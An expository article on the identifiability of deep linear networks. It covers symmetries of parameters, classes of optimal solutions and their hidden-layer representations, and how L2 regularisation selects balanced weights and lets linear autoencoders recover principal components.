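# Identifiability of deep linear networks and the interpretation of learned parameters

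## What does it mean to identify a network's parameters?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training picks values for the parameters so that the function's outputs match some data. Statisticians call a model identifiable if complete knowledge of its observable behaviour would determine its parameters. For a neural network, that behaviour is the function it computes. This function almost never determines the parameters completely, because several settings of them give the same function. How many settings do so, and how much they differ, depends on how the network is built. Mathematicians can work out much of this exactly for the deep linear network, which is a simplified case.

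### From layers to a single map

A network processes its input in stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a table of numbers, its weight matrix. In an ordinary network the layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to every entry of the result. A deep linear network has no activation functions. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, write it in the form

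f(x) = Wₖ ⋯ W₂W₁x,

where x is the input and k is the number of layers. The entry of a weight matrix in row i and column j is the weight on the connection from node j of one layer to node i of the next. The matrices W₁ to Wₖ are the network's factors, and their product is a single matrix, the end-to-end map.

The training error is the sum, over all training examples, of the squared distance between the network's output and the desired output. This sum depends on the factors only through their product, so two sets of factors with the same end-to-end map have the same error on the training data and on any other data.

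The end-to-end map is linear in the input, so doubling x doubles the output, but it is not linear in the parameters. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Kohn, Merkh and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. The first layer slides a filter with weights (a, b) along three inputs to produce two numbers, which the second layer combines with weights (c, d). The end-to-end map is the row (ac, ad + bc, bd), so doubling all four weights makes the map four times as large. *Multilinear Compressive Sensing and an Application to Convolutional Linear Networks* (Malgouyres and Landsberg, 2017) states the general rule that every entry of a product of k factors is a sum of terms, each a constant times one parameter from each layer. The entries are therefore polynomials of degree k.

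This mixture is the reason for studying such networks. As a predictor, a deep linear network can do no more than ordinary linear regression, and *Compressive Sensing* (2026) concedes that it is of limited use for general machine learning. But its training error is non-convex, it has more parameters than its function needs, and gradient descent follows a nonlinear path through them. Wendin and Altafini point out that practical networks share these features, and that in deep linear networks we can understand them analytically.

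Even the function space, the set of all functions that an architecture can represent, can have an unexpected shape. Kohn and colleagues observe that ac, ad + bc and bd are the coefficients of the polynomial (az + b)(cz + d). The small network above therefore cannot represent the map (1, 0, 1), because the corresponding polynomial, z² + 1, has no real linear factors.

### One function, many parameters

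In the classical statistical definition, a model's parameters are identifiable if any two different parameter values give different probability distributions for the observed variables. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) calls this strict identifiability. The definition assumes that the distribution is known exactly, so it does not address inference from a finite sample. It is a precondition for such inference, however, because no amount of data can distinguish parameter values that give the same distribution.

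For a network, the function takes the place of the distribution. Little changes in the translation. Suppose the observed outputs are the network's outputs plus noise from a known distribution, and the inputs span the whole input space. Two parameter settings then give the same distribution exactly when they give the same end-to-end map. (If the inputs do not span the space, the data leave part of the end-to-end map open too, which is a separate problem.)

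The fibre of a function is the set of all parameter settings that produce it. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) equates the identifiability problem with computing fibres, as does *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026). A symmetry is a change of parameters that leaves the function unchanged, so it maps each setting to one in the same fibre. But the known symmetries may not connect all the settings in a fibre. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) therefore calls parameters identifiable up to a group of symmetries when, for any two settings in the same fibre, some member of the group maps one to the other. It also describes looser symmetries that preserve only the training loss. For instance, if a loss depends only on inner products between outputs, rotating all the outputs together changes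 the function but not the loss.

The smallest example is a network with one input, one hidden node and one output. If its end-to-end map multiplies by 6, the two weights must satisfy w₂·w₁ = 6. Solutions (w₁, w₂) include (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3). The fibre is the hyperbola w₂ = 6/w₁, with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The symmetry is rescaling, which multiplies w₁ by any non-zero number λ and divides w₂ by λ. Taking λ = ½ takes (2, 3) to (1, 6), and λ = −1 takes it to (−2, −3). Rescaling reaches every point of the hyperbola, so the weights are identifiable up to scaling and sign.

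A convention can remove most of that freedom. If we require |w₁| = |w₂|, only (√6, √6) and (−√6, −√6) remain. Malgouyres and Landsberg use a similar convention when they compare two networks, rescaling the layers of each so that the largest absolute value of an entry is the same in every layer.

With two nodes per layer, the weights can change in more ways without changing the function. Let W₁ and W₂ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that the network returns its input. Let Q be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Replacing W₁ with Q and W₂ with Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q is the identity. On input (x₁, x₂), the hidden nodes of the original network hold x₁ and x₂. In the new network they hold x₁ + x₂ and x₂, and the second layer subtracts the second from the first to recover x₁. Rescaling and reordering the hidden nodes cannot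 turn the first network into the second, because those operations leave exactly one non-zero entry in each row of the identity, and the first row of Q has two.

Any other invertible Q of the right size also leaves the product unchanged, since W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁), and a deeper network allows a separate Q between each pair of neighbouring layers. (Whether these replacements account for every solution depends on the widths and ranks of the matrices.) Because such replacements always exist, no single setting of the weights is the only one to achieve the lowest possible training error. Wendin and Altafini describe a loss landscape with infinitely many global minima, none of them isolated.

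It also matters to anyone who compares hidden layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, measure the similarity of two inputs in a network by the inner product of their hidden activities. In the 2×2 example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have similarity 0 in the original network and 1 in the new one, although the two networks compute the same function.

### What a claim of identifiability can mean

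A claim that an architecture is identifiable is incomplete unless it specifies which parameter settings it covers, how many solutions remain for each, and which solutions count as equivalent. Authors differ on all three points, often while using the same word. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, found over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone.

The strongest claim is that the solution is unique for every parameter setting. A one-layer network satisfies this because its only factor is its end-to-end map. The scalar network does not, even if solutions that differ only by scaling and sign count as the same. When its end-to-end map is zero, the fibre consists of the two coordinate axes. It contains both (0, 5) and (5, 0), and no rescaling turns one into the other.

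But those exceptions fill only two lines in the plane of all pairs (w₁, w₂), and lines have no area. A model is generically identifiable if it is identifiable for all parameter settings except a set of measure zero, meaning one with no volume in the parameter space. A random draw from a continuous distribution misses such a set with probability one.

Allman and colleagues argue that this is generally enough for data analysis. A good example is a mixture of Bernoulli products, in which each individual belongs to an unseen class that sets the probability of each of several yes-or-no traits. Scientists used these models for decades, including to classify bacteria, although they fail the strict definition of identifiability. Allman and colleagues show that the models are generically identifiable, up to renaming the classes, when there are enough traits for the number of classes.

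A weaker claim allows finitely many solutions. Suppose the small filter network has the end-to-end map (1, 3, 2), the coefficients of (z + 1)(z + 2). Up to scaling, its filters must be (1, 1) and (1, 2), in either order, so there are exactly two solutions. Treating a swap of the filters as another harmless change would make the solution unique, but that would make little sense if the goal was to learn which filter is in which layer.

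The terminology here is especially easy to misread. *Latent tree models* (2017) calls a model generically identifiable when it has finitely many solutions outside a set of measure zero. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) calls this finite identifiability, treating solutions that differ only by reordering or rescaling the nodes as the same. It uses "globally identifiable" when there is only one solution, counted in the same way. Its global claim still allows exceptions of measure zero, which the word "global" does not suggest.

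Counting parameters does not always show whether the number of solutions is finite. Marchetti and colleagues cite a theorem that the dimension of the function space equals the number of parameters minus the dimension of a typical fibre. The 2×2 network has eight weights and four entries in its end-to-end map, and the four entries of Q account for the remaining four dimensions. For networks with polynomial activations, *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) contrasts finite fibres, which have dimension zero, with fibres that the freedom to rescale nodes alone makes infinite.

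One has to know the dimension of the function space itself, which can be smaller than that of the space containing it. Allman and colleagues describe a statistical model, due to Goodman, with 14 parameters and distributions that lie in a 15-dimensional space. The model's distributions form only a 13-dimensional set, so infinitely many parameter settings produce a typical one, even though the larger space has enough dimensions for each setting to have its own distribution.

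*Parameter identifiability and redundancy* (2008) defines local identifiability as the existence of a single best fit within some region of the parameter space. In the scalar network with |w₁| = |w₂|, the solution (√6, √6) is locally unique because the only other solution, (−√6, −√6), lies on the other branch of the hyperbola. Without that convention, (2, 3) is not locally unique, because (2.01, 6/2.01) is also a solution, as is every point on the hyperbola between them. Local identifiability doesn't rule out solutions farther away, whether a single one or a whole curve of them.

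Papers also differ in which changes they ignore when they call parameters unique "up to" some equivalence. Malgouyres and Landsberg ignore one scale factor per layer, with the factors multiplying to 1. Usevich and colleagues ignore one scale factor per hidden node and the order of the nodes. Statisticians call reordering label swapping. A model with r unobserved classes has r! equivalent labelings, and Allman and colleagues count uniqueness up to relabeling as a form of strict identifiability.

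These lists are short enough for the remaining claim to be informative. In the 2×2 example, however, the weights are identifiable only up to an invertible matrix, meaning that every solution has W₁ = Q and W₂ = Q⁻¹ for some invertible Q. Since almost every 2×2 matrix is invertible, this places almost no restriction on W₁ alone.

### Imperfect fits, and why uniqueness matters

All of these claims assume exact knowledge of the end-to-end map. A trained network usually fits its data with some error, and two networks that fit well may have slightly different maps. Stable recovery is the guarantee that their parameters are still similar. In the formulation of Malgouyres and Landsberg, if two parameter settings fit with small errors δ and η, the distance between them, after rescaling, is at most C(δ + η) for some fixed constant C. When both errors are zero, the distance is zero, so stable recovery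 implies identifiability.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose the two weights of the scalar network must be equal and non-negative, so that the end-to-end map is w². Every map in the function space then has exactly one solution. But w = 0 and w = 0.01 give maps that differ by only 0.0001, so the difference between the weights is 100 times the difference between the maps. For w = 0 and w = 0.001 the ratio is 1,000. It grows without limit as the weights approach zero, so no fixed C can bound the difference between the weights by C times the difference between the maps.

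People want uniqueness largely because they want to interpret a network's layers. Suppose an analyst trains a network and finds that its first hidden node adds the two inputs together. A second run, from different random starting weights, reaches the same error with a first hidden node that copies x₁. Both networks compute the same function and were trained on the same data, so there is no reason to prefer either reading. "This node adds the inputs" may then describe an accident of training, such as the choice of starting weights. If a good fit determined the layers up to changes of scale or order, every successful run would support the same reading. Zhao and colleagues connect identifiability with interpreting and comparing trained networks on these grounds, and Usevich and colleagues call it critical for interpretability. Malgouyres and Landsberg ask for a stable version, in which the features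 that a network's parameters define are nearly the same in every good fit, which "seems to be the minimal condition allowing their interpretation".

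## How much can the weights of a fully connected linear network change without changing its function?

Fully connected linear networks are far from meeting this condition. Every node of one layer connects to every node of the next, so any entry of a factor can take any value. We can therefore always replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, as in the 2×2 example, and Q cancels in the product however much it mixes the hidden nodes. If the architecture forced some weights to be zero, most choices of Q would be ruled out because they would make some of those weights non-zero.

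### Counting the freedom

A linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden nodes and ten outputs has 100 weights in each layer, or 200 in total, but its end-to-end map M = W₂W₁ has only 100 entries. If M has full rank, it is invertible, and so are both factors. We can then choose any invertible matrix as W₁, and W₂ must equal MW₁⁻¹. Since almost every 10×10 matrix is invertible, all 100 first-layer weights can vary independently. The fibre therefore has 100 dimensions, and we can infer from the function only that the first layer is invertible.

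Here the replacements by Q can produce every solution from any one solution. If W₁ and W₁′ are the first layers of two solutions, Q = W₁′W₁⁻¹ turns the first solution into the second.

*The Geometry of the Set of Equivalent Linear Neural Networks* (Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, 2024) shows that for L square layers of width d with an invertible end-to-end map, the fibre is a smooth surface of dimension d²(L − 1). Adding a third 10×10 layer adds 100 weights and no new functions, and raises the fibre's dimension from 100 to 200. The surface has 2ᴸ⁻¹ separate pieces. The 10-10-10 network has two, one where the determinant of W₁ is positive and one where it is negative. A continuous path between them would have to pass through a W₁ with determinant zero, which would make the end-to-end map non-invertible.

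*Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) contains a theorem about small changes that leads to the same count. If the factors change by small matrices D₁ and D₂, the product changes by approximately D₂W₁ + W₂D₁. When W₁ is invertible, D₂W₁ alone can equal any 10×10 matrix. Small changes to the weights can therefore change the function in 100 independent directions, which leaves 200 − 100 = 100 weight directions that do not change it. Trager and colleagues also prove that adding one hidden node joins the two pieces. A 10-11-10 network has 220 weights and a 120-dimensional fibre, and its weights can move gradually between any two settings in that fibre without changing the function.

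When the end-to-end map has lower rank, Q may no longer account for every change to the weights that preserves the map. Multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves the rank of each factor, so Q cannot connect two solutions whose factors have different ranks. *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, by Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, gives an example in which a network with four inputs, six hidden nodes and five outputs computes a map of rank one. Its fibre consists of 17 surfaces, one for each possible combination of the two factors' ranks. The smallest, where both factors have rank one, has 11 dimensions. The largest has 35, one more than the 54 weights minus the 20 entries of the map.

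In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) prove that, for networks that compute the zero map, the number of weights minus the dimension of the fibre does not depend on the order of the layer widths. For example, a 1-1-2 network has three weights and a two-dimensional fibre, and a 1-2-1 network has four weights and a three-dimensional fibre, so the difference is one in both cases.

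### What the training data leave open

These counts assume that we know the whole function, but training data show what it does on only some inputs. Braun and colleagues describe every setting of the weights in a two-layer linear network that reaches the lowest possible squared error on a given data set. They assume that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. Their analysis covers any data and any training algorithm.

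The set of optimal weights can be larger than a fibre. If the training inputs of the 10-10-10 network span only seven of the ten input dimensions, the data determine 70 of the 100 degrees of freedom in the end-to-end map and leave 30 free. Near a solution with invertible factors, the optimal weights then form a surface of 130 dimensions, compared with 100 for a fibre.

Braun and colleagues sort the input directions into three kinds. A direction is unobserved if no training input has any component along it. An observed direction is relevant if it affects the best linear prediction of the targets, and irrelevant otherwise.

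For a small example, take three inputs, two hidden nodes and one output, with two training examples. The input (1, 0, 0) has target 1 and the input (0, 1, 0) has target 0. The direction of x₁ is relevant, that of x₂ is irrelevant, and that of x₃ is unobserved. Let a, b and c be the columns of the first factor, so that a holds the weights from x₁ to the two hidden nodes, and let u hold the two weights of the second layer. The output is

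(u·a)x₁ + (u·b)x₂ + (u·c)x₃,

and the training error is zero exactly when u·a = 1 and u·b = 0. The column c can be anything.

The condition u·b = 0 can hold even when b is nonzero. For example, with a = (1, 0), b = (10, 1) and u = (1, −10), the first hidden node responds ten times as strongly to the irrelevant input as to the relevant one. The second node cancels the irrelevant input's effect on the output, since 1·10 − 10·1 = 0, and the output is correct.

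In general the relevant directions are combinations of several inputs. Write the least-squares map, which is the smallest linear map that fits the data best, as USVᵀ. This is its singular value decomposition: the columns of V are the relevant input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix S contains the strength of each connection between them. The first factor of any optimal network then has the form

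W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ,

where Pᵢ and Pᵤ pick out the irrelevant and unobserved parts of the input. Q now has one column for each relevant direction, and these columns can be any linearly independent vectors. Γ₂ is arbitrary, and Γ₁ is nearly so. The second factor undoes Q and cancels whatever the irrelevant inputs contributed. On hidden directions that no training input reaches, it can do anything.

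Γ₁ must leave that cancellation possible, which requires that the hidden vectors of relevant and irrelevant inputs never coincide except at zero. Braun and colleagues express this requirement as an inequality between two ranks, which is necessary but not sufficient. With one relevant and two irrelevant directions, a first layer can satisfy the inequality and still send the relevant direction and one irrelevant direction to the same hidden vector, so no second layer could map them to different outputs.

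### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues call the full set of optimal weights general linear solutions, and they identify three smaller classes within it. The weights in each class minimise a different sum of squares while keeping the training error at its minimum.

| Class | What it minimises, besides training error | Conditions in the small example |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | u·a = 1, u·b = 0 |
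| Least-squares | Entries of the end-to-end map | u·a = 1, u·b = 0, u·c = 0 |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activities on the training inputs, plus second-layer weights | a = u with length 1, b = 0 |
| Minimum weight-norm | Weights of both layers | a = u with length 1, b = 0, c = 0 |

The output of a least-squares solution does not depend on unobserved inputs, but its hidden activity can. In the example above, the column c can be (10, 1) because the second layer cancels it, as it does b. On the training inputs, least-squares solutions allow the same wide range of hidden activities as general solutions. In the example, a and b can take any values except those where a is zero or b is a non-zero multiple of a.

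The two minimum-norm classes remove most of this freedom. The irrelevant column b only adds to the sum of squares, so it must be zero. Given u·a = 1, the sum |a|² + |u|² is smallest when a and u are equal unit vectors. A minimum representation-norm solution can still have any c, because no training input activates those weights. It may therefore fail to be a least-squares solution. For example, with a = u = c = (1, 0), the network outputs x₁ + x₃.

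Within the general and least-squares classes, solutions for the same data set can have different similarity matrices, which list the inner product of the hidden activities for every pair of training inputs. For example, the weights a = (1, 0) and b = (10, 1) give the two training inputs a similarity of 10, while a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) give 0. Within each minimum-norm class, all solutions for a given data set have the same similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues call the hidden layers of general and least-squares solutions task-agnostic and those of minimum-norm solutions task-specific.

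But the two minimum-norm classes can have different matrices. Suppose the relevant training example is (2, 0, 0) with target 2, so that the required map stays the same. A minimum weight-norm solution keeps |a| = 1, which gives the hidden activity a length of 2 and the input a self-similarity of 4. A minimum representation-norm solution makes the hidden activity and u equal in length, so the activity has length √2 and the self-similarity is 2. In general, the minimum weight-norm matrix depends on the geometry of both the inputs and the task, while the minimum representation-norm matrix reflects the part of the targets that a linear map can fit. The two matrices agree if the inputs are whitened, meaning that they vary equally in all directions.

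Even a unique similarity matrix does not determine what any single node does, because rotating or reflecting all the hidden activities together preserves every inner product. In the small example, a can be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.6, 0.8), so the signal may be carried by the first node, the second or both. For the 10-10-10 network with a full-rank map, the minimum weight-norm solutions still form a 45-dimensional surface, 45 being the number of independent rotations in ten-dimensional space. Norm penalties or suitable gradient descent can bring about this reduction from 100 dimensions to 45, but it hardly helps an analyst label individual nodes.

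Braun and colleagues illustrated the contrast with a task in which 16 items are arranged in a binary tree. Each item has a random vector of 16 numbers as input. Its target has 31 entries that mark its place in the tree, so a pea gets a 1 for "alive" and for "plant" and a 0 for "animal". They found a least-squares solution whose hidden activities form the shape of an elephant. The similarity matrix of these activities has a lot of structure, but none of it reflects the tree. In a minimum representation-norm solution, the hidden activities look arbitrary, but their similarity matrix shows the tree clearly. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the random input vectors partly obscure the tree in the similarity matrix. The elephant does not depend on unobserved input directions, because 16 random vectors almost surely span all 16 input dimensions.

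### Comparing hidden layers along a random walk

Researchers often compare the internal activity of networks with that of other networks or brains. To test what such comparisons reveal, Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through their sets of solutions. The networks had six inputs, 16 hidden nodes and two outputs, and the task had four random training examples. The examples impose only eight equations on the 128 weights, so the optimal weights form a surface of 120 dimensions. Of the six input directions, two are relevant, two are irrelevant and two are unobserved.

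Each walk lasted 100 steps. For least-squares solutions, each step added a little noise to both factors, applied gradient descent to return to the lowest training error, and then enforced the additional constraints. For the minimum-norm classes, each step perturbed the free matrices in the formulas and recomputed the weights.

They first compared networks by linear predictivity, which fits a linear regression from the hidden activities of one network to those of another. Many researchers take a high R², the share of variance that the regression explains, as evidence that two systems process information similarly. Over ten walks, R² was on average only slightly higher for pairs that computed the same function than for pairs that computed different ones. R² depended more on the class of solution. Between networks with different functions, prediction worked best from a least-squares solution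 and worst from a minimum weight-norm one. Between networks with the same function, it worked worst from a minimum-norm solution to a least-squares one.

Braun and colleagues attribute this to rank. A task-agnostic hidden layer also carries the irrelevant directions, and no linear regression can reconstruct these from a layer that has discarded them. The small size of the task probably exaggerates the effect. A least-squares solution typically represents the four training inputs as four linearly independent vectors, which a linear regression can map onto any four targets. Since R² was computed on the same inputs used to fit the regression, a high value was almost certain here, whatever the other network computed.

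Their second comparison, representational similarity analysis, measures the distance between the hidden activities of every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two networks' distances instead of matching their activities directly. Whenever one of the networks was a least-squares solution, the correlation fluctuated unpredictably along the walk, even if both networks computed the same function throughout. Four inputs give only six distances, so large swings are easy to get. The correlation stayed constant between minimum-norm solutions, as the theorems imply, but it was imperfect between a minimum weight-norm and a minimum representation-norm solution of the same task, because their similarity matrices differ.

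In the last simulation, Braun and colleagues fitted the best linear decoder to the hidden layer at the start of a walk and kept it fixed while the network's weights changed. The decoder's error rose quickly, although the network's output on the training data stayed the same. The 2×2 example from the previous section shows why. The original network's second layer is the identity. After Q changes the hidden activities from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₂), the original second layer returns x₁ + x₂ instead of x₁.

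Neuroscientists have observed that animals' neural responses to a stimulus can also drift over time while behaviour remains stable. The simulation shows that such drift is compatible with an unchanged function, but not that brains drift for this reason. Conversely, changing only the second layer changes the function but leaves the hidden activities exactly the same.

### What robustness demands of the hidden layer

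Many different hidden layers can produce the same function, so it is puzzling that representations in trained networks and brains often reflect the task. Such representations may have some other advantage. Braun and colleagues examine three candidates: lower error on new data, tolerance of noise in the inputs, and tolerance of noise in the weights.

Two of these requirements, low error on new data and robustness to input noise, depend on the weights only through the end-to-end map. Q changes the hidden layer without changing this map, so no requirement on the map can rule out task-agnostic hidden layers.

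The theorem also describes which of the solutions that are optimal on the first data set have the lowest error on a second. Their end-to-end map is the least-squares map plus a correction that acts only on unobserved directions. In the small example, suppose the second data set contains the input (0, 0, 1) with target 5. The network then needs u·c = 5, and a suitable c exists for every permitted choice of a, b and u. The hidden activities on the original training inputs therefore carry no information about how low the error on new data can go. The theorem only shows what is possible, and training methods that generalise well might still tend to produce task-specific layers for other reasons.

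For input noise, suppose that every input coordinate receives independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The expected error is then

½σ²‖W₂W₁‖² + constant,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Exactly the least-squares solutions minimise this, and their hidden layers are as flexible as those of general solutions.

Noise in the weights is different because it acts on each factor separately. Noise in the second layer multiplies the hidden activities, so large activities amplify it. Noise in the first layer passes through the second layer, so large second-layer weights amplify it too. With the noise variances scaled suitably, the expected error over P training examples is

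(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant)/2P,

where the columns of X are the training inputs. This is the quantity that defines the minimum representation-norm solutions, so they and no others are the most robust. The differences can be large. In the small example, the weights a = (1, 0), b = (10, 1) and u = (1, −10) give ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² = 102 + 101 = 203, while the minimum is 2.

When both kinds of noise are present and the inputs are whitened, the two minimum-norm classes coincide and are again the only optimal solutions. Without whitening, the optimal solution depends on the input statistics, and Braun and colleagues do not describe it explicitly. They suggest that a shared need for robust parameters could explain why artificial and biological networks develop similar representations, but they regard this as a bias of some systems, not a general principle.

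### Networks with ReLU activations

The exact formulas apply only to linear networks, so Braun and colleagues ran experiments on ReLU networks, whose hidden nodes replace negative values with zero. They trained networks with 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden nodes and ten outputs to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. They started from small random weights, which tend to produce task-specific hidden layers, and trained for 30 passes through 50,000 images.

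In one experiment, an optimiser reshaped the hidden activities for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set. This is a much weaker requirement than keeping the function the same. The predicted digit is the one with the largest output, so all ten outputs can change as long as the same one stays largest, and the constraint does not cover images outside the training set. The experiment therefore shows how little the training labels restrict a hidden layer, but not that two ReLU networks with the same function can differ this much.

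Other manipulations support stronger claims.

| Manipulation | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Scaling: multiply a node's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number | The output for every input |
| Nuisance nodes: add nodes with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | The output for every input |
| Duplication: copy a node and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | The output for every input |
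| Input-null change: alter the first-layer weights along unobserved directions | The output for inputs in the span of the training images |
| Elephant picture | The predicted labels of the training images |

Braun and colleagues could still produce a task-agnostic similarity matrix with manipulations that preserve the outputs exactly. For example, nuisance nodes add to the inner products between hidden activities but contribute nothing to the output. Adding them widens the network, as duplicating nodes does, so these comparisons are between networks of different sizes. None of the manipulations mixes nodes as freely as Q does in a linear network, because applying a ReLU to a mixture of nodes generally gives a different result from applying it to each node and then mixing the results.

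The input-null change preserves the network's outputs on the training data, but not on every input. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights from that pixel can take any value without affecting the training outputs. Changing them would alter the outputs for an image with ink at that spot or random noise in the pixels.

To test whether the noise theorems carry over to ReLU networks, Braun and colleagues applied the four output-preserving manipulations to networks from eight random starts and measured the test error. Under input noise, only the input-null change made the networks worse. Under weight noise, networks with scaled, nuisance or duplicated nodes deteriorated faster than the originals, though duplication did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out. The input-null change had no effect in this test, which used clean images. These results match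 the linear theory, but they cover only four manipulations, not the full set of equivalent ReLU networks. With almost no noise, none of the manipulations raised the test error, so accuracy on held-out digits could not be used to distinguish the original hidden layers from the altered ones.

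## Can regularisation or training single out one set of weights?

Equivalent networks can have the same test accuracy, but each training run ends at one particular setting of the weights. That setting depends on the initial weights and on any penalty the analyst adds to the training error.

The most common penalty is a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, known as L2 regularisation or weight decay. In the scalar network with w₂w₁ = 6, this sum is 37 for the weights (1, 6) and 13 for (2, 3). In general,

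w₁² + w₂² = (|w₁| − |w₂|)² + 2|w₁w₂| = (|w₁| − |w₂|)² + 12,

so the minimum is 12, and only (√6, √6) and (−√6, −√6) reach it. The penalty leaves nothing open except a sign.

The penalty also changes the function a little. Minimising (6 − w₂w₁)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²) gives a product of 6 − λ instead of 6, as long as λ is below 6. The penalty selects among exact solutions without worsening the fit only in the limit as λ approaches 0.

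For matrices, take the 2×2 network that returns its input, whose solutions are W₁ = Q and W₂ = Q⁻¹. Let s₁ and s₂ be the singular values of Q, the factors by which it stretches two perpendicular directions. Q⁻¹ stretches by 1/s₁ and 1/s₂, so the sum of all squared weights is

s₁² + 1/s₁² + s₂² + 1/s₂².

A positive number and its reciprocal add up to at least 2, with equality only at 1. The sum is therefore smallest, at 4, when Q preserves all lengths, which makes it a rotation or a reflection. The Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) gives 6. The penalty can't narrow the choice further, because rotating or reflecting the hidden layer doesn't change the sum of squares of either factor.

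Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, prove the general version for any number of square layers with an invertible end-to-end map. The sum of squares is smallest exactly when the layers are balanced, meaning that

Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ = WₗWₗᵀ

for every pair of neighbours. In the scalar network this says w₂² = w₁². Balanced solutions for the same map differ only by a rotation or reflection of each hidden layer. With three 10×10 layers, the penalty cuts the 200 dimensions of the fibre to 90.

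### Linear autoencoders

The weights can still contain useful information after a rotation of the hidden layer, and the best-studied case is the linear autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input through a narrow hidden layer. In the linear version, an encoder W₁ compresses m inputs into k hidden values, and a decoder W₂ reconstructs the inputs from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error E = ‖X − W₂W₁X‖², where each column of X is a data point and every input has mean zero.

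The best reconstruction uses the principal directions of the data. The first is the direction in which the data vary most, the second is the direction perpendicular to the first in which they vary most, and so on. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds them as the eigenvectors of XXᵀ. The eigenvalue σᵢ² is the sum of squares of the data along direction i.

Suppose there are three uncorrelated inputs with variances 9, 4 and 1, and two hidden nodes. The best network keeps x₁ and x₂ and drops x₃, but its hidden nodes can compute any two linearly independent combinations of x₁ and x₂. In general, the solutions are W₁ = QUᵀ and W₂ = UQ⁻¹, where the columns of U are the top k principal directions. Q can be any invertible matrix, so the network learns the subspace that these directions span but not the directions themselves.

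Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) began *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* with Elad Plaut's puzzling 2018 report that the singular vectors of a trained linear autoencoder's decoder do reveal the principal directions. Kunin and colleagues read the code and realised that training had included an L2 penalty. They then compared three objectives.

| Objective | Factor by which the optimal map multiplies direction i | Freedom in the hidden layer | Where the principal directions appear |
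|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | Any invertible Q | Only as a subspace |
| E + λ‖W₂W₁‖² | σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) | Any invertible Q | Singular vectors of the end-to-end map |
| E + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) | 1 − λ/σᵢ² | Rotation or reflection | Singular vectors of the end-to-end map and of the decoder |

A penalty on the product, like any other condition on the end-to-end map, leaves Q free. When the penalty applies to each factor separately, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder at every minimum, and

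W₂ = U√(I − λS⁻²) Oᵀ,

where S is the diagonal matrix of the σᵢ and O is any rotation or reflection. O mixes the hidden nodes but does not touch the output side of the decoder. With λ = 1 in the example, the decoder has singular values √(8/9) ≈ 0.94 along x₁ and √(3/4) ≈ 0.87 along x₂, whatever O is.

The directions can be recovered only because these two numbers differ. If the eigenvalues were equal, the penalty would shrink both directions equally, and any two perpendicular directions in their plane would serve as singular vectors. Kunin and colleagues therefore assume distinct eigenvalues. PCA needs the same assumption, since data that vary equally in all directions have no principal directions. The penalty must also stay below the eigenvalues of interest. With λ = 5, the network in the example would lose x₂ entirely.

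In their main experiment, Kunin and colleagues trained autoencoders with ten hidden nodes on a 20×20 data matrix with singular values 1 to 20, using λ = 10. Only the separate penalties brought the encoder close to the transpose of the decoder. The eigenvalues of the trained maps matched the predicted curves. They also trained autoencoders with nine hidden nodes on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Again, only the separate penalties gave a decoder whose singular vectors matched the principal directions up to sign.

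### Giving each component its own node

An analyst who wants to label hidden nodes still has the rotation O to deal with. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, removed it by penalising the nodes unequally. Their objective is

E/n + Σᵢ λᵢ(‖row i of W₁‖² + ‖column i of W₂‖²), with 0 < λ₁ < ⋯ < λₖ,

where n is the number of data points. Dividing by n turns the eigenvalues into variances.

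Suppose the variances are 9, 4 and 1, and the penalties on the two nodes are 1 and 2. If the first node carries x₁ and the second x₂, the lowest value of the objective is 5.89. If the nodes swap components, it is 6.31. The objective is lower when the component with more variance goes to the node with the smaller penalty. Bao and colleagues prove that, when the top k variances are distinct and all exceed λₖ, every global minimum assigns component i to node i, up to sign, and there are no other local minima.

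Training approaches this solution by first finding the right subspace and then, much more slowly, rotating the hidden layer within it. Any departure from the subspace raises the reconstruction error steeply, while rotation within it changes the objective much less, so the loss surface resembles a narrow circular valley with a gently sloping floor. Gradient descent must take small steps to stay stable between the steep walls, so it moves slowly along the floor.

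The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature at the minimum, measures how bad this is. Bao and colleagues show that it is at least

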